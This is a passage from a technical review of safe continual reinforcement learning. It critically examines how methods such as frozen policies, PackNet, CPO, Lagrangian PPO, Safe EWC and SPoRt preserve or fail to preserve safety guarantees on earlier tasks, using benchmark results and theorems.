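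Test results for the old policy also stay valid after every update, so a statistical bound on its violation rate needs no new test. But the frozen policy keeps its faults. If it falls into a hole in 2% of episodes, it will continue to do so regardless of what the agent later learns about holes.

### What has to stay the same

Keeping old parameters unchanged preserves a safety guarantee only if the original policy was proved safe, and none of these three papers includes such a proof. Their experiments measure game scores, success rates and classification accuracy. Freezing a policy that scored well preserves its score but doesn't show whether it is safe.

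With PackNet, the proof must also cover the policy as it stands after pruning and retraining. A proof for the policy before pruning does not guarantee that the final policy is safe, because pruning changes the network's outputs and retraining does not fully restore them. In Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments, pruning 75% of the weights raised the error on the first task from 28.4% to 30.9%, even after retraining.

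Freezing the weights does not preserve a policy's behaviour if another part of the computation can change. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the signals inside a network using running averages. Suppose a policy takes the safe action when a signal exceeds its running average. In a hazardous state the signal is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, so the agent acts safely. If training on a new task raises the average to 0.7, the agent takes the unsafe action in that state, although no weight has changed. Mallya and Lazebnik avoid this by freezing the averages and the bias terms after the first task. Many reinforcement learning programs also normalise observations with running averages, which need to be frozen as well.

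A shared encoder, a network that turns camera images into a short list of features for every policy, creates the same problem. Fine-tuning it on a new task changes the features the old policy receives for the same image. Malagón and colleagues therefore require each module's inputs to stay consistent after freezing. They either give every module its own encoder or use a shared one without fine-tuning it.

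Finally, the proof holds only if the source task has not changed. A proof for a robot with good brakes does not cover the same robot with worn brakes. Every guarantee about a source task has this limitation, but a frozen policy also cannot adapt to the wear, and the proof would not cover a retrained policy. Engineers can verify the stored parameters with a checksum, but finding out whether the task still matches the proof's assumptions is much harder.

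### When the task label is wrong

In the earlier example, a square has a hole to its left in the source task and a hole to its right in the downstream task. The source policy moves right from that square, the downstream policy moves left, and each has a valid proof for its own task. If the agent is in the source task but the task detector labels it as the downstream task, the agent moves left and falls, even though no parameter has changed and both proofs are correct. The failure comes from the detector, which chooses between the policies, and nobody has proved anything about it.

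The combined system can still have a guarantee if someone can bound the detector's errors. Until the first wrong label, the agent behaves exactly as the proved policy would, so its chance of a violation in a source episode is at most that policy's chance plus the chance of at least one wrong label. If the detector chooses once per episode and errs 1% of the time, it adds at most one percentage point. If it chooses at every step and errs independently 0.1% of the time, a 50-step episode has a 4.9% chance of containing a wrong label. Many of these errors would be harmless, since the two policies may agree or both act safely, but proving this requires checking the downstream policy in source-task states.

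The agent can also be unable to detect the task before it has to act. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a view of continual learning in which the task is an unobserved part of the state that the agent must infer. If the agent sees only its own position, and the two tasks differ only in where the holes are, its first evidence about the task may be a fall. An unsure agent could take only actions that are safe in every possible task, but on the square with a hole on either side, no such action may exist.

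*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) acknowledges that progressive networks and PackNet guarantee a lack of forgetting. However, it objects that they need the task's identity at inference, when the trained network is in use, and calls such conditions "far from real life". The objection is fair for a car that drives from a dry road onto ice. It is weaker for a factory robot that receives its jobs from a scheduling system, because each job comes with a task label that engineers can check by ordinary means.

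Anisimov and colleagues claim the first parameter-space certificate for source-task safety during adaptation in reinforcement learning. The older freezing methods are consistent with that claim, because they fix one policy and certify no region in which the parameters may move. Anisimov and colleagues also more broadly claim the first method that can formally guarantee source-task safety during adaptation. That seems too strong where a reliable task label exists, since a policy proved safe on the source task keeps that guarantee if it is saved and run there unchanged. They describe architecture methods as "orthogonal" to their own, but one of their two test environments includes the task label in the state, so the two are alternatives there.

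### Continual World

The best-known comparison of these methods in reinforcement learning is the benchmark *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021). It has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, including hammering, closing a faucet, pushing an object and unplugging a peg. The main sequence, CW20, runs through all ten twice, with one million training steps per task.

The benchmark reports forgetting and the average success rate over all tasks at the end of the sequence. It also reports forward transfer, which compares the average success rate during training, A, with that of a network trained from scratch, B:

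forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B).

If the new network averages 0.6 during training and the reference network 0.5, forward transfer is 0.2. Negative values mean that earlier training slowed the agent down. Wołczyk and colleagues typically ran 20 random seeds per method. Their results on CW20 included the following:

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
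| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay with all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

PackNet retained everything and still learned new tasks nearly as fast as fine-tuning. Replay has a low forgetting score mainly because it learned so little to begin with. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that it learned poorly because it also forced the critic, the network that estimates future reward, to fit old tasks. With EWC and PackNet, they constrained only the policy. Leaving the critic unconstrained doesn't weaken an inherited guarantee, since the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training.

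PackNet had advantages that a deployed agent might lack. It used 5% of the weights for each of the twenty tasks, which required knowing the number of tasks in advance. It set aside new weights even when the first ten tasks were repeated, and its performance fell in the second half. Every method, including EWC, had a separate output layer for each task and so depended on task labels. Wołczyk and colleagues note that the agent could not have inferred the task from its observations.

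Later experiments do not reproduce PackNet's lead. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) reports that the original tasks had faulty reward functions, which a second version corrected, so old and new scores are not directly comparable. Malagón and colleagues ran the same sequence on the corrected tasks with ten seeds. PackNet's final success was 0.24, compared with 0.41 for progressive networks, 0.42 for CompoNet and 0.37 for fine-tuning with a saved copy after every task. The standard deviations were close to 0.5, so these results do not reliably rank the top three. Saving copies did about as well as progressive networks and CompoNet on these tasks. On a sequence of variants of the Atari game Freeway, however, it scored 0.81 and CompoNet scored 0.94.

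None of these scores measures safety. Continual World counts an attempt as a success if the object ends up close enough to its goal, so an arm that hits something on the way can still succeed. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) offers a newer suite with more realistic physics. Some of its arm tasks follow Continual World, and a wheeled robot carries a bumper sensor. The sensor could register collisions, but the suite is meant to study whether agents forget earlier policies. The experiments by Coursey and colleagues include Safe Continual World, a variant of Continual World with safety costs.

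## Safe reinforcement learning combined with continual learning: the Vanderbilt experiments

Unlike the methods above, safe reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to keep costs under a limit while the agent trains on a task, but few of them handle a sequence of tasks. Coursey and colleagues tested algorithms from both fields, and combinations of the two, on simulated robots whose bodies or jobs change during training. One of these algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO), has a theorem about cost, but it covers only the task the agent is currently training on.

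### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the cost limit, not just the final one. CPO changes the policy in small steps. At each step it starts from the current policy πₖ and looks for the new policy π that gives the highest average advantage A(s, a), subject to two conditions:

- C(πₖ) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
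- average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following πₖ, compared with following πₖ from the start. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The first condition requires the current policy's cost plus the predicted change to stay within the limit d. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, so the second condition keeps each step small.

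The prediction is not exact. The agent only has data from states that the old policy visits, and the new policy will visit a somewhat different set. The theorem bounds the resulting error:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, which Coursey and colleagues used for CPO, and a common discount factor of γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so even with a cost limit of zero, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07.

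Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep the cost within the limit exactly, but they don't use it because its steps might be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. The version people run is looser than the theorem assumes because it replaces the objective and the cost condition with linear approximations, estimates them from samples, and shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the conditions. This kept costs close to the limit in the original experiments, but *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO missed the limit on all four of the paper's test tasks because of approximation errors.

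The theorem concerns one fixed constrained Markov decision process. C is the cost in that task, d is the task's limit, and the averages are over states the agent visits there. When training moves to a new task, the update no longer includes the old task's cost, so many small steps can together produce a policy that is dangerous on the old task. Anisimov and colleagues make the same point about CPO and two similar algorithms.

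CPO accepts several constraints, so an engineer could add the old task's cost as one of them. The theorem would then bound it too, at every update. But estimating that cost requires running the current policy in the old environment, or in a good simulation of it, throughout training on the new task.

The theorem's guarantee can also fail on the new task, because it assumes that some policy within one small step of the current one satisfies the cost condition. A robot that has just lost a leg may be so far over the limit that no such policy exists. CPO then takes a recovery step intended only to reduce the cost, and the theorem does not limit how high the cost may be in the meantime.

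### Lagrangian PPO

Lagrangian PPO puts a price on cost. It trains the policy to maximise the usual PPO objective for reward minus ν times the same objective for cost, where ν is an adjustable multiplier. In its simplest form, the multiplier changes after each update according to

ν ← max(0, ν + α (C(π) − d)).

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 125 and α is 0.01, each update raises ν by 1, until the penalty for violations exceeds the reward they bring. When the cost is below the limit, ν falls and the agent can take more risk.

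Achiam and colleagues point out that methods of this kind satisfy the constraint only once training has converged. In one test, an agent's cost stayed close to the limit until the agent learned to run, around iteration 350, and then rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns against treating these methods as hard safety filters, since the policy can break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting. A change of task can produce the same delay, because a multiplier that was large enough for the old task may be too small for the new one. A variant called CPPO-PID is meant to respond faster by adjusting the multiplier according to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, the accumulated excess and whether the cost is rising.

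### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues built three benchmarks. In Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity, a two-legged simulated robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. The robot's condition changes every million steps, in the order intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. Damaged Ant Velocity uses the same sequence for a four-legged robot, which loses either both back legs or both front legs and has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. The speed limits stay the same throughout.

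Safe Continual World modifies the robot-arm benchmark Continual World. The arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, spending two million steps on each task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands at a random position between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step.

In the running tasks, safety conflicts with reward because moving faster earns more reward but also incurs a safety cost. In the arm tasks, the agent can in principle avoid the mug and still finish the task.

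The agent is told when the task changes, which EWC needs to know to save its parameters and Fisher values at the right moment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies a setting in which the agent has to estimate when the task changes. Its method, LILAC+, detects the current conditions, forecasts the next ones and tightens the safety constraints to match. In a simulated motorway-merging task, LILAC+ had fewer violations than methods with fixed constraints, but Tomashevskiy notes that his claims depend on how good the estimates are.

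The constraints are soft, so an episode continues even if the mug falls over. Coursey and colleagues run each of their eight algorithms with five random seeds.

### Two ways to add safety to EWC

Two of the eight algorithms are the group's own, and both add information about cost to PPO with EWC. Safe EWC comes from an earlier paper by the group, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*. It subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward:

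r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − 5 C(s, a).

Here C(s, a) is the cost of a single step. The agent then trains on r′ with the ordinary EWC penalty. The 2025 paper got the factor of 5 by dividing the highest reward of PPO with EWC by its highest cost, to make reward and cost equally important.

This factor suits the running tasks. HalfCheetah's reward per step is roughly its speed, so going just over the limit changes the reward from about 3.2 to −1.8. The agent would gain by speeding only above about 8.2 metres per second. But Coursey and colleagues kept the same factor for the arm, where a fallen mug has a cost of 90 per step, so the penalty is 450. Achiam and colleagues had already found that results can be very sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. In one of their tasks, agents ignored the constraint with a coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

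Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone and changes the importance of each weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)² / (c + 1),

where c is the cost of the sampled step. A step with no cost counts fully, and a step with a high cost counts for little. The idea is to let the network forget weights that produced unsafe behaviour and keep the ones that produced safe behaviour.

On the running tasks, this weighting can't change much. The cost of a step is either 0 or 1, so a sample's weight is either 1 or ½, and no parameter loses more than half its importance. CF-EWC also gives the agent no incentive to become safe. If PPO has learned to run too fast, CF-EWC protects the fast policy slightly less than ordinary EWC does, but the next task still rewards running fast.

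### Results

The table shows averages over all tasks and seeds for seven of the algorithms. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the range of rewards. For Safe Continual World, forgetting is based on success rate instead of reward. Cost is the total cost over one visit to a task.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Arm success | Arm forgetting | Arm cost |
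|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

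On HalfCheetah, PPO with EWC forgot as much as plain PPO and broke the speed limit nearly as often. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the lowest forgetting in the table. Experience replay, an eighth algorithm not in the table, forgot slightly less (0.173), but its final reward was only 505, and it ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

The cost results on Ant were similar, with totals of 312 for Safe EWC, 886 for CPO and 11,062 for PPO with EWC. Forgetting was low for every algorithm except CPO (0.303), mainly because most agents were still improving until late in the sequence and had little performance to lose.

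Safe EWC did much worse on the arm, where it finished only 14% of its attempts, compared with 85% for CPO. Its cost was about a third of CPO's, but it succeeded on 39% of button attempts, 3% of faucet attempts and no drawer attempts. Its forgetting was low because it had learned so little.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning methods tend to forget more. Their figures support this for CPO but not for Lagrangian PPO or CPPO-PID. Neither of these two has a mechanism against forgetting, yet on HalfCheetah CPPO-PID forgot exactly as much as PPO with EWC, and on Ant Lagrangian PPO forgot almost nothing. Unlike the other methods, CPO is based on trust region policy optimization, and on HalfCheetah it also had a larger network and a higher learning rate. Any of these differences might explain its forgetting better than the safety constraint does.

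It is also unclear how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC. The experiments include PPO with EWC alone and PPO with both EWC and the cost penalty, but not PPO with the cost penalty alone. The low costs may come entirely from the changed reward.

### Violations when the task changes

The safety rules never changed in these experiments, but violations still increased at the start of new tasks. On the arm benchmark, CPO's cost jumped when the agent first moved from the faucet to the button, and again when it returned to the button later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues take this to mean that CPO "catastrophically forgets its adherence to safety constraints when the reward signal changes".

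The two jumps are evidence of different problems. At the first, the agent had never trained on the button task, so it had no safe behaviour on that task to forget. It had learned to avoid the mug while reaching for a faucet, and that behaviour did not carry over to a new movement. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the agent had trained on the button task for two million steps. This result comes closest of any in the paper to showing that training on later tasks made a policy less safe on an earlier one.

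Safe EWC showed no such jumps in this comparison, but its total cost on the button task was about 42,200, compared with about 8,400 for CPO, which also succeeded every time. Plain PPO, which ignores the mug, had a total cost of only about 4,300. A method can therefore avoid a jump in cost at the moment of change and still tilt the mug more overall, and a low cost on a task may only mean that the easiest path rarely touches the mug.

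Even a short burst of violations could be serious for a robot in the real world. *Who Improves the Robot* (2026), which discusses robots that keep learning after deployment, recommends checking cost estimates and uncertainty bounds against current physical conditions before the robot explores further. It also recommends pausing exploration if no trial is safe under those conditions. None of the eight algorithms includes such a check.

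Since no existing method solved the problem, Coursey and colleagues want future methods to retain safety constraints explicitly. They suggest using EWC to protect the weights that matter for safety, or a replay buffer to rehearse safety-critical states. Either would address the right problem, but neither would guarantee that the constraints are retained, because EWC and replay have known weaknesses.

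### What the cost totals measure

The experiments were not designed to test whether an updated policy is still safe on an old task. That would require training on the old task, then on the new one, then running the resulting policy on the old task without further training and recording the cost. Coursey and colleagues do something similar for reward, comparing 20 episodes at the end of one visit to a task with 20 at the start of the next, but they report no such comparison for cost. Their cost figure is the total over all training on a task, including early exploration and any relearning after a return.

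A total of this kind can hide whether an agent forgot how to stay safe on an earlier task. Suppose an agent causes 100 violations on its first visit to a task before learning to avoid them. By its second visit it has forgotten how, so it causes another 100 before learning again. A second agent causes 200 violations on its first visit and none on its second. Both average 100 violations per visit, but only the second agent stayed safe when it returned to the task.

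The totals also make weak agents look safe. A robot that runs slowly can't break a speed limit, and an arm that never reaches past the mug won't knock it over. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost on the arm benchmark but finished 1% of its attempts. Coursey and colleagues attribute experience replay's low cost largely to slow learning. Comparing costs only between agents with similar success rates would reduce this problem.

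The results vary widely, with only five seeds. On HalfCheetah, the cost was 393 for Safe EWC (standard deviation 452) and 496 for CPO (standard deviation 110), so the experiment does not show that Safe EWC is safer there. On the arm benchmark, PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its mean. These deviations include differences between tasks as well as between seeds. Safe EWC's advantage is clearer on Ant, where its cost was 312 ± 66 compared with 886 ± 86.

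The totals also can't easily be converted into violation rates. On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO's cost was about 20,000 per visit. If this is a sum over a million steps, as the paper's formula defines it, PPO broke the speed limit in only about 2% of them. But its final reward was 3,892 per episode, which at the usual episode length of 1,000 steps implies an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, well above the limit. The totals are therefore probably sums of periodic averages rather than of individual steps. They can still be used to rank algorithms within a benchmark.

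Coursey and colleagues set the mug's cost limit at 25 for the safe reinforcement learning algorithms, explaining that a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable. But these algorithms limit the total cost of an episode, not the tilt at any one moment. Over 500 steps, a total of 25 allows an average tilt of 0.05 degrees, and a single step with the mug on its side adds more than three times the limit. If the code applies the limit this way, the constraint was far stricter than intended, which might partly explain why Lagrangian PPO and CPPO-PID so rarely finished a task.

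### A penalty that may have had no effect

Coursey and colleagues also tested a version of Safe EWC that adds 5 times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On HalfCheetah, the cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss.

The figures suggest a simpler explanation. The modified version has a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, forgetting of 0.242 and a cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4, exactly the same as PPO with EWC and no cost penalty. Even a weak penalty would normally change the results slightly.

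The identical results suggest that the cost term has no gradient with respect to the network's parameters, though a copying error could also explain them. Once the agent has acted, the recorded cost is a fixed number. Adding it to the loss raises the loss by the same amount whatever the parameters are, so it doesn't change the gradient. With the same random seeds, training would then proceed exactly as it would without the cost term. A cost in the reward does affect training, because PPO makes actions more or less likely based on the reward.

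If this explanation is right, a penalty of 5,000 times the cost would have done no better than a penalty of 5 times the cost, and the ablation would not show how strong a properly constructed cost term in the loss needs to be. Lagrangian PPO has such a term, since its cost objective depends on the new policy's action probabilities.

### The earlier experiments

The group's 2025 paper used the same HalfCheetah and Ant sequences, also with five seeds, but compared only CPO, PPO with EWC and Safe EWC. Its results were more favorable to Safe EWC, which matched or beat CPO on cost in nearly every task and forgot less. The paper reports no problems with the factor of 5; those appeared only when the group added the arm.

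The two papers disagree on individual tasks. For HalfCheetah without its front leg, the costs were:

| Algorithm | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 629.7 ± 298.7 | 39.0 ± 38.7 |
| Safe EWC | 17.4 ± 19.9 | 358.7 ± 612.6 |

Safe EWC looked far safer than CPO on this task in 2025, but the result reversed in 2026. The group had retuned the algorithms' settings in between, which may explain part of the reversal, and chance may explain some of the rest. Averaged over the three HalfCheetah tasks, Safe EWC had a lower cost than CPO both times, at 364 compared with 601 in 2025 and 393 compared with 496 in 2026.

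CPO's costs and rewards on Ant are the same in both papers, apart from rounding. The later paper therefore probably reuses the earlier runs, so its Ant results for CPO should not count as an independent replication.

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) combine the two fields differently and come closer to testing old tasks directly. They train a robot arm in a simulation with widely varying physical properties, using an algorithm that adjusts the update when the reward and safety gradients conflict. They then adapt the policy to one target position at a time, with an EWC penalty on the policy and a cost limit a tenth as high as before. After each adaptation, they save the policy and test it on that target and the others.

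Josifovski and colleagues object that putting safety into the reward, as Safe EWC does, gives no formal guarantee. Their own method has no theorem about earlier targets either, since it relies on learned cost estimates and a soft EWC penalty. That penalty applies only to the policy, so the estimates of reward and cost remain free to change. The agent can therefore learn that a movement has become dangerous, for instance because a joint has worn, but the penalty may slow the policy change needed to avoid that movement.

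## Theorems that bound safety violations while tasks change

CPO's theorem bounds cost only on the agent's current training task. A few other theorems hold while tasks or policies change, but most of them don't cover earlier tasks either. The one that best fits a source task comes from a paper on adapting a policy within a single environment.

### A constraint for every task seen so far

Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, consider an agent that meets tasks in any order and may have to return to any of them. Each task t has its own policy parameters αₜ, which the agent builds from shared knowledge:

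αₜ = L sₜ.

Each column of the matrix L is a reusable vector of policy parameters. The coefficients sₜ determine how much of each column task t uses. Learning on one task can change L and so improve the policies for other tasks.

Each task also has a safety constraint,

Aₜ αₜ ≤ bₜ,

where the matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ set linear limits on the policy parameters. Engineers could use these to limit a robot's joint torque, acceleration or position, for example.

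Because tasks share L, training on one task can make an earlier task's policy violate its safety limit. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the source task requires the second to be at most 1. The source policy (2, 0) meets this limit. Training on another task then changes L but not the source task's coefficients, and the source policy becomes (1.2, 1.6), which violates the limit.

The algorithm therefore imposes the constraints again in every round, on all the tasks the agent has met so far. It first updates L and the coefficients to reduce the loss, ignoring the constraints. It then adjusts L to preserve the length of each task's parameter vector but not its direction, so this step could still allow the change from (2, 0) to (1.2, 1.6). Finally, it recomputes the coefficients of every task seen so far, so that each policy meets its own limits under the new L. The agent doesn't have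 to return to the old environments for this, because it has stored Aₜ and bₜ for each task.

The last step may have no solution. If L has fewer columns than the policy has parameters, L cannot produce every parameter vector. For example, with two parameters and one column, every policy lies on a line through the origin. If the two parameters are equal everywhere on that line, no policy on it is in a safe region where the first must be at least 1 and the second at most 0.5. None of the paper's five lemmas shows that a solution always exists.

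The method also depends on a task label, since the agent must know which coefficients to use. An agent with a label could store each αₜ unchanged. For a policy with ten parameters, that takes 10 numbers per task, while Aₜ and bₜ take 110. But the shared basis lets old policies keep improving, which a frozen copy can't do.

### What the regret theorem covers

The theorem in the paper is about regret: the agent's total loss over R rounds, minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of L and coefficients within the constraints. Write θⱼ for the agent's L and coefficients in round j, lⱼ for the loss on that round's task, and u for any fixed choice within the constraints. Then

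Σⱼ [lⱼ(θⱼ) − lⱼ(u)] ≤ O(√R).

The right-hand side is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than R, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Bou Ammar and colleagues contrast this with earlier lifelong learning methods, whose total regret grew in proportion to R.

The regret theorem does not bound safety violations, because its loss measures performance. It uses the constraints only to define the set that contains both θⱼ and u. Any protection for earlier tasks comes from recomputing their coefficients and does not depend on the theorem.

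Even the performance result needs some caution, because the proof replaces each loss with a linear approximation around the latest solution. A regret bound on the approximation also holds for the loss itself if the loss is convex. But this loss depends on the product of L and sₜ, and Bou Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not convex in the two together.

Anisimov and colleagues describe the method as enforcing safety constraints "but without any formal certificates". This is correct if a certificate is a proof that the policy acts safely. The method is still much closer to a guarantee than EWC is. Whenever the last step has a solution, the parameters for every past task are within their limits, however large the reward for leaving them, and EWC's penalty does not ensure this. The method lacks a proof that parameters within the limits produce safe behaviour.

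For some requirements, that proof is easy. Suppose a robot's average torque is a weighted sum of five features, each between 0 and 1. If every weight is at most 1, the average torque is at most 5. But the policies in the paper add Gaussian noise to their actions, so a single torque could still exceed 5. Avoiding an obstacle is harder to express this way, because a collision depends on how the robot moves as well as on the weights.

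Bou Ammar and colleagues did not test whether old tasks stay within their limits. They created ten versions each of a mass on a spring, a pole balanced on a cart and a simulated quadrotor, but in the constraint tests the agent saw the same task in every round. On the quadrotor, the agent's parameters were within the limits after one observation of the task, compared with 545 for an ordinary policy gradient method and 510 for an earlier lifelong method. The other two methods had no constraints, so the comparison mainly confirms that the projection works.

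### What a sublinear bound on violations allows

Researchers in constrained online learning have also proved bounds of this form for safety, with total violation over R rounds at most of order √R. If the constant is 1, the total violation can reach 100 units over 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, the maximum average falls to 0.001, but the maximum total rises to 1,000.

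Such a bound doesn't determine which tasks the violations occur on. Suppose each fall counts as one unit of violation, and the source task comes up in 100 of the 10,000 rounds. An agent that falls every time it returns to the source task, and never on any other task, satisfies the bound. If the source task never comes up again, the agent's behaviour there doesn't count towards the total.

If the total violation is the sum of the differences between the cost C and the limit d, a round that is one unit under the limit cancels a round that is one unit over. Summing only the excess, max(0, C − d), prevents this.

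A bound of this kind would protect a source task only if it applied to each task separately and included the current policy's expected cost on the source task in every round, even rounds in which that task did not appear.

### Lifetime, continuing and all-time safety

Several newer methods have names that suggest lasting safety, but they usually address safety over time on one task. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Provably Lifetime Safe RL, where "lifetime" means the period from the start of training to operation in a single constrained Markov decision process.

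The agent first trains on stored data, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone. The resulting network takes a target total reward and a target total cost as extra inputs. The actual cost often differs from the target, so the method then searches for good targets in the real environment, starting from a pair known to be safe. It models the results with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each untried pair. It tries only pairs that should meet the cost limit even on a pessimistic estimate.

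The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the expected cost stays within the limit for every pair the method tries. The safety margin grows with each test so that the guarantee covers all of them together. With 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.0 standard deviations at the first test and 5.9 at the hundredth. The guarantee depends on the safe starting pair, on the Gaussian process being a good model, and on a known bound on how fast cost changes with the targets.

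Wachi and colleagues compared seven methods on nine simulated robot tasks, and only theirs met the cost limit on all nine. The same kind of network with conventionally chosen targets exceeded the limit on two. The researchers warn that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice because the guarantee is probabilistic and accurate Gaussian process models are not always feasible.

The theorem does not cover earlier tasks, but an operator could extend it to them in a limited way. The network's weights stay fixed after the first stage, so the agent could store a safe pair of targets for the source task and reuse it whenever a task label indicates that task. This is the same frozen-policy argument, and it fails if someone retrains the network.

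*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) also studies one unchanging task. Its "continuing task" is one that runs without resets, such as the work of a robot that nobody can keep returning to its starting point. The algorithm adjusts the weight on safety in much the same way as Lagrangian PPO. The main theorem gives conditions under which an update computed from the robot's current state also improves the policy measured from its original starting state.

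The paper also converts a limit on discounted violations into a probability of staying safe, but only if a much safer policy exists. With a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of leaving the safe set within 100 steps requires a policy whose chance of ever leaving it is at most about 0.02%. Discounting is part of the reason, because a violation at step 100 counts only 37% as much as one at the start, so the limit must be tight enough to exclude late violations too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave a guarantee of safety during training to future work.

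*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) studies meta-learning on a changing stream of tasks. In meta-learning, an agent learns starting parameters from which it can master each new task quickly. The method also applies a mask to the learned policy that makes unsafe actions very unlikely, but the small risk at each step adds up over a long episode.

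The mask protects the agent on its current task as long as it is the right mask for that task. An agent that returns to an earlier task would need that task's mask and a way to tell when to use it. By then, the policy underneath may no longer produce safe actions on that task.

### Limiting how much more likely an action can become

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, take a base policy with a known bound on its chance of a violation and limit how far a new policy can depart from it. For every state s and action a, the new policy must satisfy

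π_new(a | s) ≤ α π_base(a | s),

with α at least 1. The limit applies only to increases, so the new policy may take any action less often or stop taking it.

The probability of a particular episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. If only the policy changes, each action contributes a factor of at most α. An episode of T steps therefore becomes at most α^T times as likely. Summing over all episodes that contain a violation gives

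ε_new ≤ ε_base α^T,

where ε_base and ε_new are upper bounds on the two policies' chances of a violation per episode.

The bound grows exponentially with episode length. The table lists its value for a base policy with a 0.001 chance of violation.

| α | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0027 | 0.0073 |
| 1.05 | 0.0027 | 0.13 | above 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.087 | above 1 | above 1 |

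A bound above 1 carries no information. At α = 1.05, the bound exceeds 1 after 142 steps. To keep it at 0.01 over an episode of 1,000 steps, α can be at most 1.0023, which leaves almost no room to learn.

The exception is a base policy that never causes a violation. Zero times α^T is zero, so the new policy would also never cause one, for any α and any episode length. But tests alone can't establish that a violation rate is exactly zero, and the Gaussian policies in the paper give every action some probability density, so they don't exclude any action.

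Cloete and colleagues find ε_base by running the base policy for many episodes and calculating a statistical upper bound. To enforce the ratio limit, they replace the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest permitted one. This takes a few milliseconds, and the agent must keep the base policy available while it runs.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. Failing at either counted as a violation. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and capped episodes at 21 steps. About 10,000 test episodes gave an ε_base of 0.009. They then trained the robot to reach the goal faster. At α = 1.12, the theorem bounded the chance of a violation at about 0.1, and the average successful episode became only 2.1% shorter. At α of about 1.25, the bound reached 1.

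The new policies were far safer in practice than the theorem could guarantee. A statistical bound from 1,000 test episodes stayed at about 0.025 as α rose to 1.25. For the policy trained with the limit in place, the bound was still about 0.025 at α = 100, where successful episodes were 14.3% shorter. A policy trained without regard to the hazard became much more dangerous at α = 100, and its average path crossed the hazard. So for most useful changes to a policy, the evidence of safety comes from testing afterwards.

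### SPoRt as a source-task guarantee

Cloete and colleagues adapt a policy to a new reward in an unchanged environment. They do not consider forgetting on earlier tasks, as Anisimov and colleagues point out. But their proof does not depend on where the adapted policy was trained, so if an engineer measures ε_base on the source task, the bound also applies to the adapted policy when it runs on that task.

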